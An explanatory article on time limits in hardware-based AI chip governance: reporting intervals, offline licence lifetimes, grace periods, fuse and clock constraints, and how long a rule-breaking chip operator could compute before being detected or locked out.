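# Reporting intervals and offline grace periods for AI chips with built-in compliance checks

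## Which time limits govern a chip that reports on its own use?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a computer chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that check, report or enforce rules on the chip's use. Since about 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed them as a way to govern artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI systems depend on a small class of expensive chips. Some proposals would have the chip send regular reports to a regulator, while others would have it stop working unless the regulator kept renewing its licence. Both kinds need rules for how often the chip must make contact and how long it may go without. These time limits affect how much a rule-breaker can do before anyone notices or the chip stops, and how easily a cut cable or a crash in the regulator's systems could shut down a data centre that follows the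 rules.

### Why governments care about these chips

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. One Nvidia H100, the usual reference model in this literature, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and real training might reach 40% of that peak. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak, one H100 would take nearly 8,000 years to perform that many, while 100,000 of them would take 29 days.

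*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses. The chips exchange intermediate results over very fast links throughout a run, so the cluster behaves much like one machine, and one stopped chip can hold up many others.

The first thing governments want to know is where the chips are. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably learn who holds a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. The paper describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors,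 and then shipped them to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Governments also want to know what the chips are used for. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers report their own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

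### What an attestation proves

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are already common outside AI governance. They keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The remote check relies on attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement about its identity and state that a distant party can verify.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could report on its own computation. The chip generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside a protected part of the chip, and the public key goes to the regulator in advance. Meters on the chip count a measure of its workload, such as clock cycles. The chip signs the count with its private key, and the regulator uses the public key to confirm that the count came from that chip and nobody altered it on the way.

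A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the meter counted correctly. Users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips, so the counters are useless for enforcement, though they work for debugging. A thief who extracted a chip's private key could also load it into another chip, which could then impersonate the first.

Even an accurate attestation covers a chip's use only up to the moment of signing, so the regulator learns nothing about later use until the next one arrives. If the chip has a counter that can only go up, the next report will show all the work done in between, but the regulator will still learn of it late, or never if the chip stops reporting.

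### Reporting informs, licensing stops

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, distinguishes "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that an outsider can check, from "operating licenses", which somebody must periodically renew. The difference matters most when a report or renewal doesn't arrive.

Under a pure reporting scheme, a chip keeps computing even if a report is missing. The regulator loses information, and nothing further happens unless someone notices the gap, asks about it and acts. Under a licensing scheme, the chip needs a licence, a signed message that permits it to run for a set time or a set amount of work. If no new licence arrives, the chip eventually locks, meaning that it refuses normal work until it receives a valid one. A lost renewal can therefore leave the operator unable to use the machine.

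O'Gara and colleagues examine four mechanisms. Two mainly provide information: verifiable records of training and use, and location checks. A third, verifying which chips are wired together in a cluster, can provide information or enforce a cap on cluster size. Only the fourth, "offline licensing", makes a chip's operation depend on renewing a licence. It needs a meter to track use, the licence itself, and a way to throttle the chip when the licence runs out. The licence carries the issuer's signature, the identity number of the one chip it fits and a serial number, so that an operator can't forge it, share it among chips or use it twice. In the version from RAND, a US research institute, throttling cuts the chip to 1% of its computational performance, which makes it effectively useless for a training run.

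O'Gara and colleagues mostly have in mind licences that run out after a set amount of computation, so they have no fixed length in days. An allowance of 10²¹ FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at the training pace assumed above, and nearly four months at a quarter of that pace. It would last an idle chip for ever, and an operator could stockpile licences and use them all at once. They propose to fix this with a tamper-resistant clock on the chip, so that a licence also expires on a set date and its limit can be stated in days.

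### The timeline of a single chip

Six settings fix the timing of a scheme that uses both reports and licences. The values on the right are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting interval, R | normal time between two reports from a chip | 1 day |
| Tolerated silence, S | how long a report may be overdue before anyone follows it up | 3 days |
| Review time, P | time the regulator needs to judge a report or a silence and decide | 5 days |
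| Renewal interval, r | normal time between two licence renewals | 7 days |
| Offline grace period, G | how long a chip may keep working after a due renewal has failed | 23 days |
| Licence lifetime, L | how long a chip can run on one licence | 30 days |

Suppose the chip reports and renews on day 0, then immediately loses its connection. It doesn't matter yet whether a digger cut the cable or the owner unplugged it.

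| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Last report and last renewal |
| 1 | A report falls due and does not arrive |
| 4 | The tolerated silence ends and the regulator starts to inquire |
| 7 | A renewal falls due and fails; the grace period begins |
| 9 | The regulator finishes its review and decides what to do |
| 30 | The grace period and the licence end together; the chip locks |

The licence lifetime is the renewal interval plus the grace period, L = r + G. A disconnected chip can't receive an extension, so the licence it already holds must cover the grace period. A regulator that wants weekly renewals and 23 days of grace therefore has to sign 30-day licences and replace each one after a week. If it signed 7-day licences, the grace period would be zero and the first missed renewal would lock the chip.

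An honest operator can count on only G (23 days) offline, because the network may fail just before a renewal is due. A cheater can get the full 30 days by disconnecting right after receiving a fresh licence.

The timeline also shows why one number isn't enough to describe how tight a scheme is. The regulator reaches its decision on day 9, but the chip runs until day 30 because refusing further licences doesn't cancel the one already on the chip. Worst-case detection time is the longest a violation can go unnoticed by the regulator, and here it depends on the reporting settings and the review. Worst-case running time is the longest a chip can keep working after a violation begins, whether or not anyone has noticed. If the chip disconnects when the violation begins, it can run for at most L. If it stays connected, it may keep receiving new licences until the regulator has judged its reports,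 and can then run until the last one expires.

### What "every 30 days" can mean

The reporting interval, the licence lifetime and the grace period are easy to mix up in a rule that a chip must "check in every 30 days", partly because the chip may well report its use and renew its licence in the same exchange.

A drafter could use the same 30-day phrase for any of three time limits. If the 30 days are a reporting interval, a missed check-in prompts an inquiry and the chip never locks. If they are a licence lifetime, a chip that loses contact stops within 30 days of its last renewal. If they are a grace period added to the renewal interval, the chip stops 37 days after its last renewal when renewals are weekly, and 60 days after it when they are monthly.

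Tightening each setting also has a different effect. Moving from monthly to daily reports lets the regulator notice a silent chip much sooner, but only a shorter licence lifetime reduces how long the chip can run. More frequent renewals are not necessarily stricter. With L held at 30 days, going from weekly to daily renewal lengthens the grace period from 23 days to 29. This gives the honest operator more slack without changing the maximum time a cheater can run the chip, but it requires more traffic with the regulator.

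These time limits assume that the chip is normally connected. Some developers keep their most sensitive clusters air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) to protect their models from theft. O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms to accommodate this where possible. Someone would then have to carry reports out and licences in, and the intervals could be no shorter than the time between trips.

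### Where the idea came from

When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. Most of the idea's current details come from two 2024 reports. In January, CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required one, a current licence, which CNAS compared to the product keys that unlock commercial software. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, worked out offline licensing and listed what a chip might meter, from elapsed time and energy to arithmetic operations and data moved to memory.

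O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They list how much work one licence should allow as an open question. Smaller allowances require more frequent renewals, which they say has "costs and benefits from a governance perspective", but they do not elaborate.

They do note that false alerts become a bigger problem as a cluster grows. An enclosure might wrongly sense tampering, for instance, and even if such errors are rare on any one chip, they can disrupt a run across thousands. If each chip had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of locking by mistake, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one chip a day on average.

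### What exists and what is only proposed

Most of the components needed for reporting are already commercially available. An H100 has secret keys fused in at manufacture, checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can produce attestations. Nvidia also offers a monitoring service that data-centre owners can choose to install. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and judged that estimating a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal is a near-term prospect that needs engineering but no basic research.

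Licensing is further off, although commercial versions exist. Intel On Demand, for example, makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of a processor. But a state would be a stronger opponent than a commercial customer, and CNAS warns that commercial security features generally do not anticipate a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. An owner who can slow the clock or reset the meter can extend a 30-day licence indefinitely. Ansari places both tamper-resistant metering and built-in off-switches among the mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. These include James Petrie's licence designs. His earlier designs relied on firmware, while *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security circuits spread across a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies a more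 ambitious proposal to international security. That proposal would add a separate processor to each device to make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour.

No US law yet requires chips to report on their own use. The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to secure chips with some means of detecting diversion, was still a bill in mid-November 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists it as one of three candidates for inclusion in the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December.

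CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to engineer a properly secured version, and Ansari adds about four more years before enough of the world's chips would have it. In the meantime, CNAS suggests using firmware updates to put an early form of licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. The first values of L and G used in practice may therefore have to suit chips whose locks a determined owner can break.

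## How does a chip know that its licence has run out?

CNAS and RAND outlined offline licensing. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) details a minimal version that a chip maker could add to existing chips with a firmware update. He roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and something more robust would take six.

In this design, the chip keeps a balance of permitted use. Each licence adds to the balance, the chip's activity reduces it, and the chip stops when the balance reaches zero. The hard parts are deciding what to count and preventing the owner from adding to the balance without the regulator.

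### From start-up to halt

In Petrie's scheme, the chip counts clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces its circuits. Each licence file includes the number of cycles it allows, along with the usual chip number, serial number and signature.

1. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and is no older than a minimum version recorded on the chip. Otherwise an owner could load firmware that contains no licensing code.
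2. The firmware looks for a licence in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
3. It makes four checks. The chip number in the licence must match the chip's own. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance must make sense, which a negative number would not. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware, so nobody can swap in another key without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
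4. If the licence passes, the firmware records its serial number as used, adds the allowance to the balance and lets the chip work normally.
5. While the chip runs, the firmware subtracts each cycle from the balance.
6. At zero the chip halts and returns to the second step. If the memory holds another valid licence, the chip carries on with that one. If not, it reports an error, requests more licences and does no computation until one arrives.

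The chip doesn't need its own network connection for any of this. Its owner can collect the chip numbers and apply for a licence by email or through a web portal. The regulator can ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. Petrie suggests that chip makers could then distribute the signed licences from their existing servers.

The chip requests a new licence only after its balance reaches zero, so a chip with a single licence has no grace period. Petrie would ideally store several licences on the chip in advance. The spares would act as a grace period, but they would also let a cheater keep using the chip for longer.

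Switching the chip off erases whatever remains of the licence, so the chip needs another one when it restarts. To keep the remainder, it would need memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. O'Gara and colleagues sketch a design in which the chip copies its usage count to flash memory at regular intervals, such as once an hour, because flash is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. If the electricity failed, a capacitor would supply enough power to save the latest count, so an honest operator would lose almost none of the licence in a restart.

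### Cycles, operations or days

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second) uses these up in 6.8 days, and one running at 2.0 GHz does so in 5.8 days. In that time, an H100 training at 40% of its peak speed would perform between 2.0 × 10²⁰ and 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take 29 days at that pace and need five such licences per chip. A regulator that issued them one at a time would have four chances after the run began to stop it by withholding the next licence.

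Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, they follow running time closely, and a chip probably has several clocks whose counts the firmware could compare to detect tampering. He also didn't need a measure that distinguished types of work, because he only wanted to turn chips on or off. But a cycle count can't make a licence expire on a set date. An owner who ran the chip at half speed would stretch the same licence to between 12 and 14 days, though the owner would gain no extra computation.

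*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, would instead give each chip a budget in FLOP and shut it down or severely slow it when the budget runs out. A FLOP budget suits an agreement meant to stop training runs above a certain size. The choice of unit matters most when a chip is idle, because it then uses none of its FLOP budget.

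| Unit of the allowance | Chip on but idle | Chip switched off | What the licence limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Runs down as usual | Runs down, if the clock has its own power | The date on which the chip stops |
| Clock cycles | Runs down, but more slowly if the chip lowers its clock speed | Stops running down; in Petrie's firmware design the rest is lost | Time switched on, at a given clock speed |
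| Operations | Hardly runs down | Stops running down; the rest survives only if the chip saves its count | Computation |

If a cluster stands idle for a week while its operator waits for a part, a seven-day calendar licence will have expired by the time work resumes. A licence that allows a set number of operations is fairer to the operator, because nearly all of the allowance will remain.

Counting operations also requires choosing which ones to count. O'Gara and colleagues list separate meters for floating-point arithmetic, used for high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer arithmetic, used for a faster kind. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss training that used integer arithmetic. Using several meters at once would make tampering harder and let a regulator adjust if training methods changed. A cycle count avoids the problem because it rises whatever work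 the chip is doing, and even when the chip is idle.

Suppose a disconnected chip must stop within 30 days. A limit on clock cycles can enforce this only if the chip stays switched on and runs at a known speed, and a limit on operations can't enforce it at all. The licence therefore also needs the expiry date and clock that O'Gara and colleagues propose.

### Why fuses limit the renewal interval

The firmware must keep a record of which licences it has used, because an owner who could erase that record could reuse one licence indefinitely. Ordinary flash memory isn't safe enough, since someone with access to it could restore an earlier state. Signing the record wouldn't solve this, because the earlier record would also have a valid signature.

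Petrie's more secure option uses fuses, tiny elements that the chip can burn once and nobody can restore. The chip can't use them to count in ordinary binary, because going from 01 to 10 would mean restoring a burnt fuse. Instead, it has to burn one more fuse for every licence. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. He infers from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 has suitable memory, but he could not tell how much of it is free.

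Over five years, a chip with 100 spare bits can accept a new licence every 18 days on average. With 50 bits the interval is 36 days, and with 20 it is three months. Weekly renewal would need about 260 bits.

Restarts also use up fuses, because each restart erases the current licence and the chip has to burn a bit for the next one. If a chip with 100 bits took 18-day licences and restarted once a month, it would burn two bits a month. After four years and two months, it would have none left and could accept no more licences.

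The fuses therefore set a minimum for the renewal interval r. Because L = r + G, the licence lifetime has the same minimum, even with no grace period. Petrie proposes allowing more use per licence. For a chip that runs continuously for five years on 100 bits, each licence would have to allow about 3 × 10¹⁵ cycles, three times as many as in his example.

### Asking the regulator at every start

Petrie also describes a method for chips without suitable memory. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing a random number. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. The chip then works for a set number of operations before it must make another request.

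An old reply is useless because it answers an old random number. The chip therefore doesn't need to record past licences or burn fuses, and it can renew its licence as often as the network and the regulator's servers allow. An owner can't stockpile replies for future starts either, since the regulator can't sign a number that the chip hasn't yet produced.

The drawback of random challenges is that the chip must contact the regulator every time it starts. A data centre that loses both its power and its network can restart on stored licences, if it has them, but with random challenges it stays down until it can reach the regulator. A longer grace period doesn't help, because it covers only chips that stay switched on.

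Petrie notes that the regulator could immediately approve requests from chips it had already authorised. Even so, a cluster of 100,000 chips recovering from a power cut would send 100,000 requests at about the same time. At an air-gapped site, somebody would have to carry the requests out and the replies back before any chip could start, whereas ordinary licences can be stored on site until they are needed.

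### Moving the lock into the circuit

A firmware lock has single points of failure. If an attacker got past the firmware check, for example, the rest of the licensing procedure would offer no protection. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie moves the lock into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times.

Each copy, which he calls a security block, generates its own random numbers, checks the replies and keeps its own balance. The regulator's public key is part of the block's wiring, so the block needs no secret that a thief could extract. The block also controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a circuit that adds numbers or one that routes data. When the block's balance reaches zero, that logic stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

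The balance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid reply raises it by a set amount, and each operation that the block allows lowers it by one. The balance therefore measures only the operations that pass through that block, not the chip's total FLOP.

Petrie describes this as a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops arriving. A regulator can't reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place, so it can only withhold permission to continue. Petrie recognises that a network failure would have the same effect on an honest operator, so he recommends licences valid for days. He also suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups.

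The repetition is meant to make an attack expensive. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its security blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

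Renewing licences takes a lot of communication because every block sends its own random number and needs its own signed reply. With 1,000 blocks on each chip, a figure Petrie uses in one of his calculations, a single renewal for a cluster of 100,000 chips would take 100 million signatures.

Ansari sees a weakness in spreading the blocks across the chip, because no single tamper-proof boundary encloses them. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would again be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through that processor. Ansari considers today's performance counters the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against cheating, and would use them where operators cooperate. Petrie's approach looks stronger against attacks that must work on thousands of chips, but this judgement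 rests only on the designs, because nobody has yet built a prototype and attacked it.

Petrie would put several types of block on each chip, in case one has an unforeseen flaw. Two of the extra types bring back a limit on renewals. One of these two replaces the random number with a counter made of antifuses, which the chip can also write only once. He gives the counter 2,000 bits, enough for daily licences over five years.

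The other type uses no cryptography. The block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie plans monthly licences for this type and allows for roughly 100 over five years, which leaves some room for restarts. These would reveal at most half of the secret, while daily licences could reveal all of it within 200 days.

| Method | What each licence uses up | Shortest average interval over five years |
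|---|---|---|
| Firmware with 50 spare fuse bits | 1 bit | 36 days |
| Firmware with 100 spare fuse bits | 1 bit | 18 days |
| Security block with 2,000 antifuse bits | 1 bit | 22 hours |
| Security block with 10,000 secret bits | Up to 50 bits | 18 days, at 100 licences |
| Random challenge | Nothing | No limit from memory |

### Protecting the licence record, the meter and the clock

Spare licences let an owner keep running a chip after the regulator has stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, the regulator could demand an attestation that the chip had used the earlier ones. Expiry dates would also make old spares unusable. The regulator would still have to decide how many licences to issue at a time. A larger batch means less paperwork for the owner but leaves the regulator less able to halt chips in an emergency.

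Fuses and random challenges stop an owner from replaying a used licence, but neither protects the meter. If the meter counts too little, every licence lasts longer than the regulator intended. O'Gara and colleagues want meters that the user can't control and that reset only when permitted, such as at renewal. Petrie suggests that the chip take several readings and compare them. If they disagreed, the chip would discard the rest of its allowance, so an attacker would lose that allowance with each failed attempt. An honest operator with a faulty meter could lose it too. The chip must also compare the meter with the allowance often enough to stop on time, and Petrie suggests tying that comparison to operations that happen frequently and are hard to disable.

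Physical changes to a chip are harder to rule out. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a permanent mark. It thinks this could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

A security hole in the firmware can also undo the time limit. If a manufacturer signs and releases a version with such a hole, a chip will run that version until the chip's recorded minimum version is raised above it, even if a later release fixes the hole. Petrie therefore wants chips to attest to their minimum version as well as the licences they have used.

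All of these protections fail if somebody steals the regulator's private key, because the thief could sign any number of valid licences. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, for instance two-thirds of an approved group. He also proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all.

Calendar licences depend on a clock that nobody can stop or set back. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers, doesn't provide one. Its clock counts only the time that the module has been switched on, according to Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the manual page for a program that reads it. A computer could be off for a month without the clock moving. The module does count its resets, and it indicates whether it may have reported a later time before. A regulator could use these readings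 to spot an interruption, but not to work out how long it lasted.

To obey expiry dates, an AI chip would need a clock that keeps running without outside power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that corrects itself for changes in temperature and pressure, and a battery inside the chip's protective enclosure. If the sensors detected something abnormal, the chip could delete the keys it needs for licensing. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a separate compliance processor for AI chips and a clock that is likewise protected by tamper detection.

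A regulator could also compare the chip's clock with its own at each renewal. Nvidia does something similar when it licenses its virtual-GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a chip. Its system refuses a licence if the customer's clock and the licence server's differ by more than ten minutes, which prevents customers from gaining time by setting their clocks back. This check can't be done while a chip is disconnected, and it sometimes denies licences to honest customers. Nvidia says a common cause of refusals is a computer that failed to adjust its clock for daylight saving time.

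## How long can a violation run before it is noticed or stopped?

If the meter, clock and licence record all work as intended, the time settings limit how long a cheater can keep going. In the worst case, the cheater knows the timetable and starts at the best possible moment. Each chip is assumed here to hold a single licence that lasts a fixed number of days.

Suppose chips report daily (R = 1), and the regulator tolerates two days of silence (S = 2) and needs four days to decide (P = 4), slightly faster than in the first example. Licences work as before, with weekly renewal (r = 7), 23 days of grace (G = 23) and a lifetime of 30 days (L = 30).

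### Silent chips and connected chips

If a chip disconnects just after sending a report, its next report is due after R. The regulator waits another S before following up, and the review takes P. The regulator therefore notices the missing report and decides what to do within R + S + P, or by day 7. The chip keeps running until its licence expires, which happens within L, or by day 30.

A violation on a chip that stays connected can be noticed sooner, but run for longer, than one on a chip that goes offline. Suppose the violation begins just after a report. The next report, on day 1, contains the evidence, and on day 5 the regulator decides to stop issuing licences. But the chip may have renewed its licence minutes before that decision, in which case it can run for another 30 days, until day 35. The limit is R + P + L.

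A cheater can gain two more days by withholding the incriminating report until just before the tolerated silence ends. If the chip keeps renewing its licence in the meantime, the limit becomes R + S + P + L, or 37 days. The regulator can prevent this by refusing to renew the licence of any chip whose report is overdue, or came late and has not yet been reviewed. The last renewal then comes before the missed report on day 1, so the chip stops by day 31. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists activity reports among the conditions that a regulator could attach to renewal. The drawback is that an honest operator would also have to wait for a review after an outage.

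| What the cheater does | Regulator has decided by | Chip stops by |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects at once | R + S + P = day 7 | L = day 30 |
| Stays connected and reports on time | R + P = day 5 | R + P + L = day 35 |
| Reports as late as possible but keeps renewing | R + S + P = day 7 | R + S + P + L = day 37 |

### Which settings shorten the run

None of these limits depends on the renewal interval r, so with daily renewal and L kept at 30 days, the connected violator could still run for 35 days. Cutting L to 7 days would reduce that to 12 days, and daily renewal would then leave six days of grace.

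| Change to the example | Silent chip stops by | Connected violator stops by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | Day 35 |
| Daily renewal, L still 30 days | Day 30 | Day 35 |
| Hourly reports | Day 30 | Day 34 |
| Review in one day | Day 30 | Day 32 |
| L = 7 days | Day 7 | Day 12 |
| L = 7 days and review in one day | Day 7 | Day 9 |

With 30-day licences, faster reporting and review make little difference to when the chip stops, but they matter more when licences are shorter. With 7-day licences, reporting and review take up 5 of the 12 days before the chip stops, and a chip that sends no reports locks at about the time the regulator finishes deciding how to respond.

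Daily renewal is harmless only if each new licence replaces the old one. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each licence adds to the chip's balance. If a regulator using that design granted 30 days' worth of work every day for a week, the chip would end the week with about 200 days' worth left. To prevent this, either the regulator would have to replace only what the chip had used, or the chip would have to cap its balance.

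Stored licences have the same effect, since each spare adds another L. With one spare, the silent chip in the example runs for 60 days and the connected violator for 65. With three spares, they run for 120 and 125 days. Petrie's attestations of used licences would limit how many spares can accumulate, and counting expiry from the day of issue would make spares issued together expire together.

### From days to computation

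How much harm a cheater can do in 30 days depends on the size of the cluster. The available computation is the number of chips times their effective speed times the running time. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The last three columns of this table use the same formula to give the longest L that keeps a silent cluster below a chosen amount of computation.

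| Chips | FLOP in 1 day | FLOP in 30 days | L for 10²⁴ FLOP | L for 10²⁵ FLOP | L for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²² | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The bottom row is realistic. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training running through interruptions, says that large training jobs commonly use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. One 30-day licence per chip would let the cluster in that row perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass that threshold, in February 2025. It estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s 145 days and require five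 licences per chip.

A connected violator can run for R + P + L, so that sum must not exceed the time in the table. With R at one day and P at four days, 100,000 chips perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the regulator has decided to refuse a licence. If the aim is to keep them below 10²⁴ FLOP, no licence lifetime is short enough, and the regulator would need reports and automatic decisions within hours.

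A licence that counts operations, like those O'Gara and colleagues describe, removes the need to convert days into FLOP. If 100,000 chips each had one licence for 10¹⁹ FLOP, together they could perform at most 10²⁴ FLOP, however fast they ran. At the assumed training speed, though, each chip would need a new licence after seven hours of work.

The 40% figure is uncertain, and it affects every time limit in the table. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, cites a ByteDance system that reached 55.2% of peak on 12,288 GPUs. At that rate, 29 days becomes 21. A regulator that wanted a guarantee would assume 100% of peak, which leaves fewer than 12 days. Hardware failures would add little to that time. Meta's Llama 3 training run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days but still spent more than 90% of its time on effective training, according to *The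 Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Any fixed setting will also allow more computation over time. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a cluster's daily output grew that fast, a regulator would have to cut a 29-day licence to less than six days within a year to keep the same limit on computation.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a lower limit on computation doesn't by itself weaken control over chips at known sites, because the regulator monitors each chip individually. But the paper describes continuous monitoring, with inspectors, cameras and power measurements on site. A licensing scheme allows days without any monitoring, and if the limit is ten times lower, that unmonitored period must be ten times shorter.

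### Fixed or random report times

The calculations so far assume that reports come at fixed times. If a violation begins at a random moment, the next report comes R/2 later on average, and never more than R later. A cheater who knows the timetable will begin just after a report and have the full R before the next one.

A chip could instead report at random times, with the same small chance of reporting at every moment, so a cheater couldn't plan around the reports. If the chip still reported once per R on average, the average wait from the start of a violation to the next report would be R, whenever the violation began. A cheater could still get lucky, because the wait would have no upper limit. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is e^(−t/R), so if R is one day, 37% of waits last more than a day, 5% more than three days and 0.09% more than a week.

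Random timing also makes it harder to tell whether a silent chip is breaking the rules, because no report is due at a set time. If 100,000 honest chips each report once a day on average, about 90 gaps of more than a week will begin every day by chance, and a regulator that investigated every week-long silence would have to investigate all of them.

As a compromise, each chip could report once per calendar day at a random time. This restores a hard maximum of two days between reports. But if a chip reports at one in the morning, its owner knows it won't report again before midnight.

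Researchers on nuclear inspections have studied how much a cheater gains by watching for inspections before starting a violation. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), Diamond worked out how to randomise a fixed number of inspections against a cheater who can't see them. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) modelled a site with a thorough check at the end of each year and one interim inspection at any time. Their model allows for inspections that miss a violation, but in the simplest case they never do. In that case, if the cheater must choose a starting date in advance, the best random plan catches the violation after 1.47 quarters on average. If the cheater can wait and watch, the average rises to two quarters, and the inspector does just as well by announcing a visit in the middle of the year.

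The second result follows from arithmetic. Suppose the interim inspection comes after t quarters on average. A violation that starts on the first day then lasts t quarters on average, and one that starts right after the inspection lasts an average of 4 − t. These averages add up to four, so at least one of them is two quarters or more.

A chip's owner can usually see when reports are sent, because they leave through the owner's network. So if each report contains a running total that can only go up, sending reports at random times gains the regulator nothing on average. It also removes the fixed limit on how long a violation can go unnoticed and the date by which each report is due.

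Random timing is useful when a cheater could otherwise remove the evidence before a check. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of whatever model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are in their memory. An inspector could later use a snapshot to identify the training run that produced it. If the chip saved snapshots on a fixed schedule, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand, so Shavit wants the chip to save them at random times.

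*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) found the same problem with human inspectors in a field experiment on Chile's September ban on selling hake, an endangered fish. Government agents visited markets on different schedules, while undercover shoppers tested whether they could still buy the fish. When visits were predictable, vendors hid the hake, or kept it on ice and claimed that fishermen had caught it in August, before the ban. Unpredictable visits reduced sales much more. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the routine faster.

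Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that US nursing homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached. They estimate that making the timing unpredictable would increase effort by the same amount as conducting 12% more inspections.

The vendors and nursing homes could fix or hide problems just before a visit, but an AI developer who pauses training before a report can't remove earlier work from a running total. The Chilean result is therefore a good reason not to inspect data centres on a timetable, but a weak argument against daily or hourly counts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) likewise recommends that inspections often come at random times and at short notice. The evidence favours fixed times for running totals and random times for snapshots and site visits.

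### One training run across several offline windows

L limits each offline window, but a training run can span many of them. Developers routinely save a model's weights so that they can resume after a crash, which is how Llama 3's training continued after 466 interruptions. A cheater could train offline for almost 30 days, save the weights, reconnect to renew the licences and disconnect again. Twelve such windows on 100,000 chips would provide 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although no single window would exceed the 30-day limit.

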